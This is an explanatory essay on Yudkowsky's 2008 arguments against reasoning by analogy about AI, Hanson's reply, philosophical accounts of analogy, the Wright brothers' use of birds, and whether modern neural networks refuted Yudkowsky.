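# Yudkowsky's "Failure By Analogy" and the limits of analogical reasoning about AI

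## What did Yudkowsky argue against analogy in 2008?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued in his blog post "Failure By Analogy" (18 November 2008) that people who reason by analogy about complicated machines usually fool themselves. Reasoning by analogy means inferring that one thing has a property because a similar thing has it. Yudkowsky's main example was AI researchers who expected their neural networks to become intelligent because the brain is also a network. The post continued an argument he had begun in "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes" on 22 June of that year.

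Teaching material from HKU, the University of Hong Kong, gives the usual form of an argument from analogy:

1. X and Y both have properties Q1 to Qn.
2. X has property P.
3. Therefore Y has property P.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, the premises of an analogical argument generally do not guarantee its conclusion but support it to varying degrees. Yudkowsky's posts are about how strong that support is when the conclusion is about a machine that nobody has built before.

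### Yudkowsky, the blog and the networks of the time

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. MIRI's page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as a founding researcher of AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

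Both posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 and covered how to correct errors of judgement such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. According to its *About* page, a few dozen people wrote for it, but Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts until Yudkowsky left for a sister blog, Less Wrong, in early 2009. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which they argued over the future of AI in late 2008.

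A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to produce its output. Training sets the connection strengths, usually by gradient descent, so programmers don't choose them by hand. The training program runs the network on an example, measures the error E in the output, and works out how E would change if each connection strength w rose slightly. It then moves every w a small step in the direction that reduces E, replacing w with w − η·∂E/∂w, where ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to w and η is a small number that sets the step size. Backpropagation, or "backprop", is an efficient way to calculate all those slopes, layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

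In 2008 neural networks were good at a few narrow tasks but came nowhere near holding a conversation. Cash machines used them to read the digits on cheques, an application that goes back to the LeNet network in the late 1980s, according to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). On MNIST, the standard test of handwritten digits, researchers had brought the error rate down to 0.40% in 2003 and 0.39% a few years later, as *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) records. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) dates the first official pattern-recognition contests won by networks with many layers to 2009, for reading joined-up handwriting. A network with 100 million adjustable numbers still counted as large that year, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022).

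### "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes"

Yudkowsky opens the June post by recalling that he has distrusted surface similarity since childhood. An old magical form of reasoning from similarity, the Law of Similarity, holds that like things are connected, so pouring water on the ground will bring rain. Yudkowsky thinks that people have given up the blatant version but keep finding new ways to invoke the law, and that it has been a major source of bad designs in AI.

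Yudkowsky's example is a researcher who boasts of a highly parallel neural network, "just like the human brain". He replies that the units programmers call neurons resemble biological neurons about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot. He adds that earthworms also have neurons and are not clever. His main objection is that nobody can copy one facet of the brain and expect everything else to come out similar. He compares this to building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it will get up and walk. He allows one exception, for a network as similar to human brains as human brains are to one another.

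For contrast, Yudkowsky describes a computer chip that does addition. The chip adds because its makers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out if each worked as specified. It does not add because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus, or because transistors and arithmetic are both "logical". A small example, not one of Yudkowsky's, shows what such a proof can look like. To add two binary digits, a circuit needs a sum output, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and a carry output, which is 1 when both are. There are only four combinations of inputs, so anyone can check that the circuit gives the right answer for each: 0+0=00, 0+1=01, 1+0=01, 1+1=10. The proof does not depend on any resemblance to an abacus.

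Yudkowsky then asks AI designers for the same kind of explanation. They should be able to tell someone who has never heard of a brain what intelligence is and how their program will produce it. He does not ask this of bystanders, but he thinks nobody could design an AI without an answer. An engineer whose chip gives 5 for 2+2 can look for the faulty step and correct it. A designer without an answer has no such step to look for when a large, complicated network fails to be intelligent, because the mistake was expecting the network's resemblance to a brain to have any effect.

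Yudkowsky's general principle is that no law makes two things that share property A also share some other property B. He says people argue as though there were such a law when they don't know how a thing works but want to argue that it will work in a particular way. They find something else that does behave that way and has a feature in common with the first thing. Sometimes a shared name is enough, as in his example of the word "neural".

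A surface analogy is a comparison based on visible resemblance, with no account of why the resemblance should matter to the property in question. Yudkowsky would replace it with a rule he had adopted by the age of fifteen and called "simulation over similarity". The rule is to ask how a thing works inside, and be able to walk through the process, before asking what else it resembles. The "deep causes" of the title are these internal causal mechanisms. He grants that things alike in some ways are often alike in others, but says that by the time anyone can rely on the likeness, they generally have some idea of what is going on inside and why the likeness holds.

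The post ends with remarks on forecasting. An outside-view forecast is based on a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, while an inside-view forecast is based on a model of how the particular case works. LessWrong's *Outside view* describes two experiments that support the outside view. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they remembered finishing earlier essays. In the other, students who pictured their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Yudkowsky accepted these results and had recommended the outside view for such tasks in an earlier post, *Planning Fallacy*.

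Yudkowsky disputed how widely analogy can be applied. One year's Christmas shopping is much like the next because the same process, with the same delays, produces both. He called such cases draws from the same "causal-structural generator" and said that reasoning from resemblance fails when the cases are less alike. He thought it failed most reliably when the forecaster is free to choose the reference class and has even a slight motive to prefer one.

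The June post follows up a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, in which Yudkowsky had worked out the reason. In the dialogue, Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. His opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why death should not be like a candle that burns out and does not light again the next day. Both can claim the outside view, but it gives them no way to settle which reference class is right. If they argued about internal processes instead, they would at least be arguing about the same thing, and they could test some of their predictions. Phaecrinon concedes that for some questions, neither this approach nor the outside view may be any use.

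### "Failure By Analogy"

In the November post, Yudkowsky returns to the comparison between neural networks and brains and asks why anyone would compare a network to a human brain rather than an earthworm's. The features that enthusiasts cited (massively parallel, distributed, asynchronous) are not specific to human brains. He then repeats a comparison from June, that a backprop network resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. The outline is vaguely right, which he calls "the spiderwebby look", but the insides have nothing in common.

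Yudkowsky adds that even if the likeness were closer, the web of neurons may not be what makes brains work well. Natural selection exerted enormous pressure on the design of brains, and neurons may simply be the material that was available. If so, an engineer who copies the neurons would miss what makes brains work well.

The post's best-known device is a test for any argument that sounds fairly good: "How shocked can I justifiably be if Reality comes back and says 'So what'?" Yudkowsky illustrates it with two extreme cases. In the first, astronomers have tracked the planets for centuries and confirmed general relativity to 14 decimal places. If they calculate where Mercury will be on 1 July 2009 and then find it in the orbit of Mars that day, they have every right to be shocked. In the second, somebody concludes that house prices will not fall next year because they have not fallen in twenty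 years. That person has no right to be shocked if prices do fall.

In terms of probability, the test is how unlikely the conclusion is to be false if the premises are true, so it applies to more than analogies. The argument about house prices extends a short record rather than comparing two different things, and it fails the test because a bad year can follow twenty good ones. Yudkowsky thinks arguments from similarity fail the test as a class. For example, a medieval alchemist coats lead with lemon glazing because both the glazing and gold are yellow, but the lead stays lead. Yudkowsky says anyone should be suspicious of a claim that a new machine will do something because it is similar to another thing that does it. He mentions inventors who gave their flying machines flapping wings, whereas the Wright brothers used calculations that did not involve birds to show that theirs would fly.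 He also mentions people who count the brain's operations per second and expect intelligence from any computer that matches the figure.

Yudkowsky's most abstract argument is that two deterministic computations with the same rules and data must give the same output, but if the input differs by a single bit, the outputs may have nothing in common. One difference in internal structure can therefore outweigh any number of similarities. For example, a program might read one bit to decide whether to save a file or erase it, so two runs that are otherwise nearly identical could have opposite results. The argument shows that this can happen, but not how often. Many single-bit changes make hardly any difference, such as one that slightly alters the colour of one dot in a photograph.

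Yudkowsky does say that analogy sometimes works, and he lists what makes it less likely to:

- the two objects are more complex and less alike;
- success depends on narrower conditions;
- the machinery that does the job is more complex;
- the person drawing the analogy knows the surface of the thing but not its mechanism.

Yudkowsky accepts that someone who crossed one river on a fallen log can reasonably push a log across another, but he says the same style of reasoning will not produce a toaster oven. Analogy can also work between nearly identical systems. If the internal structures of two processes match to as many decimal places as anyone cares to consider, results about one may almost amount to proofs about the other.

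Mathematics is the exception Yudkowsky discusses at most length. Proposition B may suggest a way to prove proposition A, but the mathematician then proves A separately. Mathematicians also get quick feedback, which teaches them which analogies to trust, and they can always see the full internal structure of what they study. Alchemists have none of these advantages, and Yudkowsky warns against inferring that analogy will work for them because it works for mathematicians.

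*Failure By Affective Analogy*, a companion post published the same day, extends the complaint to arguments that rely on good feeling. Examples include praising neural networks for being decentralised like democracies, and expecting an AI to be "Friendly" (Yudkowsky's term at the time for what is now called "aligned") because its makers gave it the properties of love and apple pie.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

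Put together, the two posts contain roughly this argument:

1. A thing behaves as it does because of its causal mechanism. Its resemblance to other things plays no part.
2. Two things can look alike and have different mechanisms, and even a small difference in mechanism can change the behaviour completely.
3. So if X and Y look alike and X has property P, it does not follow that Y has P.
4. Complex machines work only under narrow conditions, and people who argue from resemblance usually know little about the mechanism.
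5. So a surface resemblance to something that has P is almost no reason to expect P of a complex machine.

Line 3 is the weak claim that resemblance does not establish a conclusion. Lines 1 and 2 are enough to support it, and the flipped bit proves it for computations. It is also close to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of analogical arguments in general, so a defender of analogy can accept it without conceding anything.

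Line 5 is the strong claim that resemblance is nearly worthless as evidence about complex machines. Yudkowsky never states it in quite those words, and his remark that "sometimes analogy works" suggests a weaker claim, but his examples of the toaster oven and the alchemist make little sense without it. Readers have interpreted the posts this way. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, reproduced a wiki summary of the June post, according to which understanding one thing typically does not help with understanding another unless the two are especially similar at a deep level.

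Probability theory makes the difference exact. Let Q be the shared feature, for example being a web of connected units, and let P be intelligence. The weak claim is only that Pr(P given Q) is less than 1. For the strong claim, one needs the rule for updating odds:

odds of P after learning Q = odds of P before × Pr(Q given P) / Pr(Q given not-P)

Evidence is worthless when the fraction on the right equals 1, meaning that things without P have the feature as often as things with it. The earthworm is a web of neurons without much intelligence, and the more such cases there are, the closer the fraction comes to 1. The point about narrow conditions concerns the odds before we learn that a design has Q. Suppose that one design in a million would be intelligent, and that Q is ten times as common among intelligent designs as among the rest. Q is then good evidence, but it raises a design's chances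 only to about one in 100,000, so its builder should still expect it to fail.

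## How can a sound comparison be told from a surface analogy?

Robin Hanson thought Yudkowsky had drawn the line between sound comparisons and surface analogies in the wrong place. In a comment under the June post, he wrote that a few failed analogies are little reason to distrust similarity, and that a likeness that seems superficial to one person may be causal to someone who knows the right abstractions. He developed the point in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (Hanson, 2008), published on 19 November, the day after "Failure By Analogy" appeared. He defined an abstraction as a description that neglects some details to emphasise others.

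### Hanson's hammer

Hanson's example is an ordinary hammer. Which of its features matter depends on the question:

| Question | Features that matter |
|---|---|
| How much energy does it deliver? | length, mass of the head, recoil |
| Is it comfortable to hold? | radius of the handle, friction, shock absorption |
| Is it safe to hold up in a lightning storm? | length, electrical conductivity |
| What does it cost to carry in a tool kit? | volume, mass |
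| Would it look good on a wall? | texture, colour balance |

On Hanson's view, whether a feature is deep or surface depends on the question being asked. If somebody compares a hammer to a mask because they have similar textures and colours, he says the analogy is a surface one for working out how hard the hammer is to carry, but a "deep" one for judging it as wall art. The same goes for Yudkowsky's alchemist. The yellow glaze doesn't help predict whether lead will turn into gold, but it is a good guide to whether the lead will pass for gold across a dark room.

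Hanson agreed that many analogies are bad. People who can't find a relevant abstraction tend to guess from whatever features are usually interesting. He thought such guesses fail because the features have too little to do with the question.

Hanson then applied this to AI, claiming that research on innovation and economic growth offers relevant abstractions for thinking about the creation of machine minds, and that in those terms the arrival of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar events. He had earlier described all three as sudden speed-ups in growth. Yudkowsky expected an AI that improves itself to become powerful very quickly, and Hanson saw this as one more speed-up, in which the system's capacity depends on its knowledge and a new feedback channel makes that knowledge grow faster. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing models of systems like this, so Hanson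 thought their results could inform a forecast about machines that nobody had built.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, asked where Hanson had got his abstractions. Anyone who chooses an abstraction groups certain things together and treats them as alike when making predictions. Hanson grouped human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the word "singularity", and Yudkowsky thought this came very close to assuming the conclusion.

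Yudkowsky distinguished drawing boundaries by noticing similarities from drawing them by reasoning about causes. One person knows that other humans have died from drinking hemlock and predicts that Socrates will die if he drinks it. Another, who has studied Socrates' biochemistry, predicts that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles, even if nobody has seen that happen.

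Yudkowsky also thought that Hanson's own example relied on causal reasoning. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass, but shape matters too. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is a great nuisance in a tool kit, and people see this at once because they picture themselves packing the kit. Yudkowsky's other objection was that the hammer examples all assess the hammer directly, without comparing it to something else, so they lend little support to a forecast that puts AI in a class with farming.

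Hanson answered in the comments that direct assessment is always the goal, even when people use analogies, and that everyone must understand new things through abstractions drawn from old ones. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's favourite category, the "optimization process", was about as broad as Hanson's "singularity".

Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer than they sounded, because both wanted a reason why the shared feature should matter. Hanson would accept a theory that had worked on other systems as that reason, while Yudkowsky wanted a causal account of the new system, or at least of why the old theory should apply to it.

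Neither standard prevents motivated reasoning. Yudkowsky complained that a forecaster with a conclusion in mind can pick the reference class that supports it. Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy, makes a similar point about lists of similarities: advocates of an analogy stress the similarities, critics stress the differences, and there is no agreed way to count either. But a forecaster building a causal model can also choose which causes to include. One reader of the June post noted that inside-view forecasts usually do no better than outside-view ones, because the inside view invites bias, and worried that people would copy Yudkowsky without his ability to correct for that bias.

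### Analogy as a source of guesses

Several readers of "Failure By Analogy" defended analogy as a source of ideas to test. One called analogies "great guess generators" and added that nothing is ever true because of an analogy. Another said that flapping wings were a good thing to try on a flying machine, since birds flap and fly, as long as the inventor did not assume they would work. Yudkowsky had allowed mathematicians to use analogy in this way because they go on to prove the result, and these readers thought an experiment could serve the same purpose as a proof.

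Two good examples come from Bartha's entry. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then humans showed that it did. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he proposed an experiment to find out whether it would attract lightning too.

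According to Bartha, calling a hypothesis "plausible" can mean either that it has a certain probability or only that it deserves investigation. Franklin needed only the second. Even when an analogy is used only to suggest what to investigate, a bad guess can occupy researchers for years. Nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object. The real explanation came from quantum mechanics and was entirely different.

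Guessing also works best when the guess is easy to test and does little harm if wrong. Schaumann could test his on mice. Someone arguing in 2008 about how a superhuman AI would behave had nothing to test, so the argument had to rely more on the analogy.

### What the Wright brothers took from birds

Yudkowsky's example of doing without analogy was the Wright brothers. They looked at birds, but he was fairly confident that they left them out of their final calculations. The history partly supports him. According to *The Achievement of Flight*, the opening chapter of a NASA history of aerodynamics, the belief that humans had to imitate birds was a major reason mechanical flight took so long. In the Middle Ages, a handful of men died jumping from towers and flapping home-made wings. The English squire George Cayley broke with this approach in 1804 with a small fixed-wing glider. He treated lift,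 control and propulsion as separate problems, whereas his predecessors had imagined one system that did all three, as a bird does.

The calculations of lift were based on measurements. In 1900 the Wright brothers used tables by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, which implied that their first glider would carry a man at an angle of 3° in a wind of 21 miles per hour. Wright (1901) reported in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* that the glider needed a wind of about 25 miles per hour and an angle much nearer 20°. Their 1901 glider, with almost twice the wing area, also disappointed them.

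The brothers then built a wind tunnel, a box in which a fan blew air over small model wings. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* describes formal tests of 38 models, each at 45 angles, which they finished by mid-December 1901. Engineers at the time calculated lift roughly as

lift = k × wing area × (airspeed)² × a number from the tables for the wing's shape and angle

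and the brothers found that Lilienthal's tables were largely right, but that k was wrong. Its accepted value, 0.005, came from an eighteenth-century study of windmills. They had also applied the tables to wings whose proportions of length to width differed from Lilienthal's, without correcting for the difference. So one of their mistakes was itself a failed analogy, between two objects as alike as a pair of glider wings.

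Wilbur Wright considered control the real obstacle to flight, because he thought others had more or less solved the problems of wings and engines. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), a letter to an older glider designer, he described watching buzzards that a gust had tipped over. He believed they righted themselves by twisting their wingtips in opposite directions, which turned the bird into "an animated windmill". He wrote that his own machine would use this "torsion principle", which became known as wing warping.

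Orville Wright later played this down. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Critical Twist* (1989), he said he could think of nothing original the brothers had learned from birds, and compared learning from birds to learning magic from a magician, because you only see the trick once you know what to look for. Wilbur's letter deserves more weight because he wrote it at the time, nine years before the patent suits in which the origin of wing warping became an issue. But it doesn't show that birds were his only source. He had read books on how birds fly, and he discovered a practical way to twist a pair of wings while fiddling with a cardboard box.

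Birds also gave the brothers a reason to try. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899* quotes their argument that since insects, fishes, reptiles, birds and mammals all fly with very dissimilar bodies, it was reasonable to suppose that men might too. This argument from analogy is fairly good because the variety of cases suggests that flight does not depend on one particular kind of body.

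Yudkowsky's narrow claim therefore holds: resemblance to a bird did not keep the Wright Flyer in the air or let anyone calculate its lift. But the example does not support the strong claim that resemblance is nearly worthless as evidence about complex machines. The builders of flapping machines and the Wrights both copied birds, but the Wrights copied a mechanism they could explain. The end of a wing that meets the air at a larger angle gets more lift and rises, whether the wing is made of feathers or cloth. They also tested this mechanism on a kite in 1899 and a glider in 1900 before they relied on it.

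### How much a similarity is worth

Similarity can be evidence without being proof. In an invented example, a chemist has 1,000 new compounds, of which 100 relieve pain. Before any test, a compound picked at random has a 10% chance of being a painkiller.

Suppose first that the compound tastes bitter, as morphine does, and that 40 of the 100 painkillers and 180 of the other 900 compounds are bitter. Bitterness is twice as common among painkillers (40% against 20%), so the likelihood ratio is 2. Of the 220 bitter compounds, 40 are painkillers, so the chance that this compound is a painkiller rises from 10% to about 18%.

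Suppose instead that the compound makes the tails of mice curve, as morphine does, and that 60 of the painkillers (60%) do this but only 27 of the other compounds (3%). The effect is then 20 times as common among painkillers. Of the 87 compounds that have it, 60 are painkillers, so the chance that this compound is a painkiller is about 69%.

Both similarities to morphine are real, and both provide some evidence. A defender of analogy and a critic can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about a particular case, because in real cases nobody has the table of 1,000 compounds. Bartha doubts that all the information in an analogical argument can even be put into a single statement of evidence, as the formula requires. The defender and the critic need a way to tell, without the table, whether the ratio is likely to be large.

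### Gentner, Hesse and Bartha

The psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguishes sound comparisons from surface analogies by looking at relations. Her *Analogy* (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. An attribute, such as being yellow, belongs to one thing, while a relation, such as being heavier than, holds between two or more. A higher-order relation holds between relations, as when the fact that one event caused another explains a third.

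Water in a pipe and current in a wire are a good example. They look nothing like each other, but the equations have the same form:

- voltage difference = current × a constant (Ohm's law);
- pressure difference = rate of flow × a constant (Poiseuille's law).

Somebody who knows that doubling the water pressure doubles the flow can correctly infer that doubling the voltage doubles the current. By Gentner's standard, this is a far better analogy than the one between yellow-glazed lead and gold, and an analogy is better when the shared relations are more interconnected.

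Bartha has two objections to judging an analogy by shared structure. First, the shared structure can be trivial. "Has the same colour as" for swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" for lines, but no one should infer from flocks of white swans that congruent lines come in groups. Second, the conclusion can be less likely to hold for the closer match. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes and suggested that Mars might have life as well. Today's Mars is freezing, so it matches Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars, which was probably warmer. But ancient Mars was the likelier home for life, because cold hinders life.

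In work published in 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse separated the "horizontal" similarities between two cases from the "vertical" relations among the features within each case. An argument from analogy is acceptable, she held, only if the vertical relations are causal, so that the features the two cases share help to bring about the feature being inferred. The two cases must also not be known to differ in anything essential to that causal relation. For example, physicists had long treated heat as a fluid, which is neither created nor destroyed as it flows. By Hesse's rule, the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved.

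This requirement is close to Yudkowsky's demand for deep causes, and Bartha thinks it is too strict. Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve shared properties and the attraction to points, but his guess was still good because he had a strong correlation.

Bartha's own account, from 2010, keeps the vertical relations but does not require them to be causal. It requires a "prior association", meaning a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the further feature. It also requires "potential for generalization", meaning some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

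Bartha's example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube likewise have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area? Counting similarities between rectangles and boxes would not answer this, so Bartha starts from a proof of the first result. One such proof uses the rule that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. If the sides are a and b, the perimeter fixes a + b, so the area ab is largest when a = b. For a box with sides a, b and c, the surface area fixes ab + bc + ca, and the product of those three terms is the square of the volume. The rule also holds for three numbers, so the volume is largest when ab = bc = ca, which makes the box a cube. The key step in the proof for rectangles therefore has a counterpart for boxes.

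Passing Bartha's tests makes a conclusion worth taking seriously, and he does not claim that it gives a probability. Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that people typically use analogies in fields that they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. Nobody has found a general rule that separates valid analogical inferences from invalid ones, but Bartha's conditions do give a usable test. When someone argues that Y will have property P because X has P and both have Q, ask:

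1. What connects Q with P in X, and what is the evidence for the connection?
2. Why should the connection hold in Y, given the known differences between X and Y?

The tower-jumpers fail on the first question, since they could not say how flapping keeps a bird up. Someone who expects hemlock to kill Socrates because it killed other humans passes without knowing any biochemistry, since the correlation is strong and Socrates is human. Hanson could answer the first question for his growth forecast from the economics of growth. He and Yudkowsky argued over the second, whether a machine that rewrites its own program grows the way an economy does.

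### Are analogies about AI chosen to fit?

Barnett (2024) argues in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* that people who worry about AI routinely present analogies as if they were arguments. He lists ten, including Stuart Russell's comparison of AI to a superior alien species and Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of it to nuclear weapons. He objects that such comparisons give the audience a detailed picture of AI systems but establish almost nothing about how real ones work.

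Barnett also thinks that people choose analogies for their effect. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. He accepts the chimpanzee as an illustration that a well-raised AI could turn out dangerous, but not as evidence that this is likely. He makes the same objection to the evolution analogy and suggests learning within a human lifetime as an alternative. He says that people who want to use past cases as evidence should search for all the relevant ones and work out how often the outcome occurred.

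Barnett's examples show that selection happens, but he did not measure how common it is. One commenter replied that the podcast had also discussed comparing AI to a tool like Google Maps. Cotra had rejected that comparison, saying that programmers decide what Google Maps will do and write the code, whereas nobody designs a modern AI system that way. Barnett answered that few well-informed optimists think AI is like Google Maps, so the comparison was an easy target. Another commenter noted that selection occurs on the other side too, citing a comparison of AI to ballpoint pens by Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about AI risk.

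The best reply to Barnett is that he offers no alternative to analogy. He wants detailed arguments about real AI systems, but the systems in dispute do not exist yet. He calls his own picture, in which AIs join human society as helpful colleagues and friends, a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. A commenter objected that this is still reasoning by analogy, since it infers the behaviour of future systems from that of present ones. That seems right, but Barnett's comparison does much better than the chimpanzee comparison on the first question of the test, because today's models and their successors may share training methods, data and developers. He is no better placed than anyone else to answer the second question, because the worry is that more capable systems will behave differently.

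Analogies are harder to object to when they are used as illustrations. Barnett himself allows them for explaining an unfamiliar idea, and *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a collection for people who have to explain AI risk, warns that audiences can mistake them for support for an argument. The chimpanzee analogy illustrates that good behaviour in a young, weak creature does not guarantee good behaviour in a strong adult. One case is enough to make that point, and the golden retriever does not refute it. Arguing that AI will probably turn on its makers would require identifying what makes adult chimpanzees dangerous despite a kind upbringing, and then finding evidence that training produces something similar in a machine.

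## Did the success of neural networks refute the argument?

Neural networks can now do much of what readers in 2008 would have called intelligent work. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models complete about half of a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The models behind this progress are neural networks trained by gradient descent.

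In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky imagined a researcher who builds a massively parallel, complicated network and waits for intelligence to emerge. "And nothing happens", he wrote. A reader later quoted the passage under the post and remarked that it had aged poorly. Whether that is fair depends on which of these claims Yudkowsky was making:

1. Likeness to the brain is no good reason to expect a machine to be intelligent.
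2. Neural networks will not become intelligent.
3. Nobody will build an AI without first being able to explain intelligence.

Yudkowsky's claim about likeness still mostly holds. His claims about explanation and neural networks were wrong, though he stated the one about explanation much more plainly.

### Likeness as a reason

A forecast can come true even if the reason for it was poor. The networks of the 1990s were made of simple connected units, like today's, but they could do only narrow tasks such as reading cheques. In 2023 a defender of Yudkowsky argued that the network behind GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, would be useless for anything but chess if it had been trained only on chess. The network's structure would be the same, so GPT-4's broad ability must also depend on its training data and the task it learned.

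Neural networks' likeness to the brain might still have been useful evidence. The machines that have acquired broad ability since 2008 are neural networks, and programs built from hand-written logical rules have not kept up. Someone in 2008 would have done well to choose networks over rules, so the fact that a program was a network deserved more weight than Yudkowsky's voodoo doll comparison suggests. But once networks began winning contests, researchers put most of their effort into them, which gave the alternatives fewer chances. Networks may also have won because gradient descent can adjust billions of connection strengths at once, rather than because they resemble brains. Nobody has found an equally good way to improve a large set of hand-written rules.

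Brains prove that some network of neurons can be intelligent. In 2023, one LessWrong commenter called the inference from human brains to neural networks obviously correct, and admitted to having been wrong, like almost everyone else, about how soon it would produce results. The inference also assumes that artificial units can do the work of biological ones. Even if they can, it shows only that some network would succeed. The existence of brains gave a builder in 2008 no reason to think their particular network was the right one.

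### Did Yudkowsky predict that networks would fail?

Yudkowsky came close to ruling out neural networks as a route to AI. The only exception he allowed in June 2008 was for near-copies of the human brain, which, taken literally, excludes every language model in use today. In another post that year, *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, he remarked that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. Bouchard (2023) quotes this remark as evidence of his hostility in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* Yudkowsky also told a commenter that he was no fan of neurons.

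Yudkowsky qualified his criticism in the same writings. He said the 30 years of failure did not by themselves support any particular conclusion. He was at least as hard on the main rival, "good old-fashioned AI", in which programs reason with symbols and rules, and said it would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon. In a comment under the June post, he said he respected researchers who understood that gradient descent "is not magic" and is good for some things but not others. He never wrote that no neural network could think, but hardly any reader in 2008 would have concluded from his writing that neural networks would win out over other approaches.

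Yudkowsky has since conceded part of this. In March 2023, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected from stacking more layers of transformers, the design used in language models. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review of the book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, credits Yudkowsky with admitting his mistake about neural networks but complains that neither man updates his views enough.

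### Building without understanding

Yudkowsky asked AI designers to explain intelligence without pointing to the brain, and added that "no one would succeed in designing Artificial Intelligence unless they could answer". In *Failure By Affective Analogy*, he made the designer's knowledge a condition of success, arguing that a design might work if the designer knows that it will.

He developed the point in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (7 December 2008), which recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how an AI works is bad, and that ignorance cannot be what makes it work. He compared the man to someone who wants to build a flying machine but knows only that birds somehow fly, and who needs the concept of lift. He then listed five proposals for building AI:

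- buy a computer that matches the brain's operations per second and run the best available neural network algorithms on it;
- wait for the Internet to become complex enough;
- program in a huge number of common-sense facts;
- scan a human brain and duplicate its parts;
- evolve an AI by simulating natural selection.

Yudkowsky thought all five were ways to persuade yourself that you can build an AI without understanding intelligence. He conceded that this belief was "not necessarily false". He said that copying a brain or evolving an AI would eventually work, although evolution might need that Moon-sized computer. He made no such concession for the proposal to combine brain-scale computing with neural networks, which is the closest of the five to what AI companies later did.

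MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* reopened the old post for discussion. In December 2012, a few months after a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, a reader named buybuydandavis objected there that people can build things they don't understand, and that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that work better than the alternatives although nobody understands them. A 2018 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, quoted in Wikenigma's *Neural Networks*, an entry in a catalogue of unsolved questions, said that the fundamental reasons for the success of multilayer networks still "defy mathematical understanding".

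Yudkowsky's own remarks are evidence against the claim. In a 2023 TED talk, he said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. If he is right, companies have built them without the explanation he had said they would need.

Defenders reply that gradient descent does most of the building, and that it needs enormous amounts of data and computing power because it proceeds without understanding. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that working without insight makes everything "difficult and tedious and annoying", but "no one would succeed" is a much stronger claim. Defenders also reply that engineers do understand a good deal, including how training changes the connection strengths and roughly how performance improves with size. But Yudkowsky had asked for a step-by-step account of the cognitive operations that produce intelligence, and nobody could give one for GPT-4.

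Hanson made a different mistake that week when he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. He also predicted that a successful AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows. Language models fit both descriptions, because they have a fairly simple general architecture and learn from a vast quantity of human writing.

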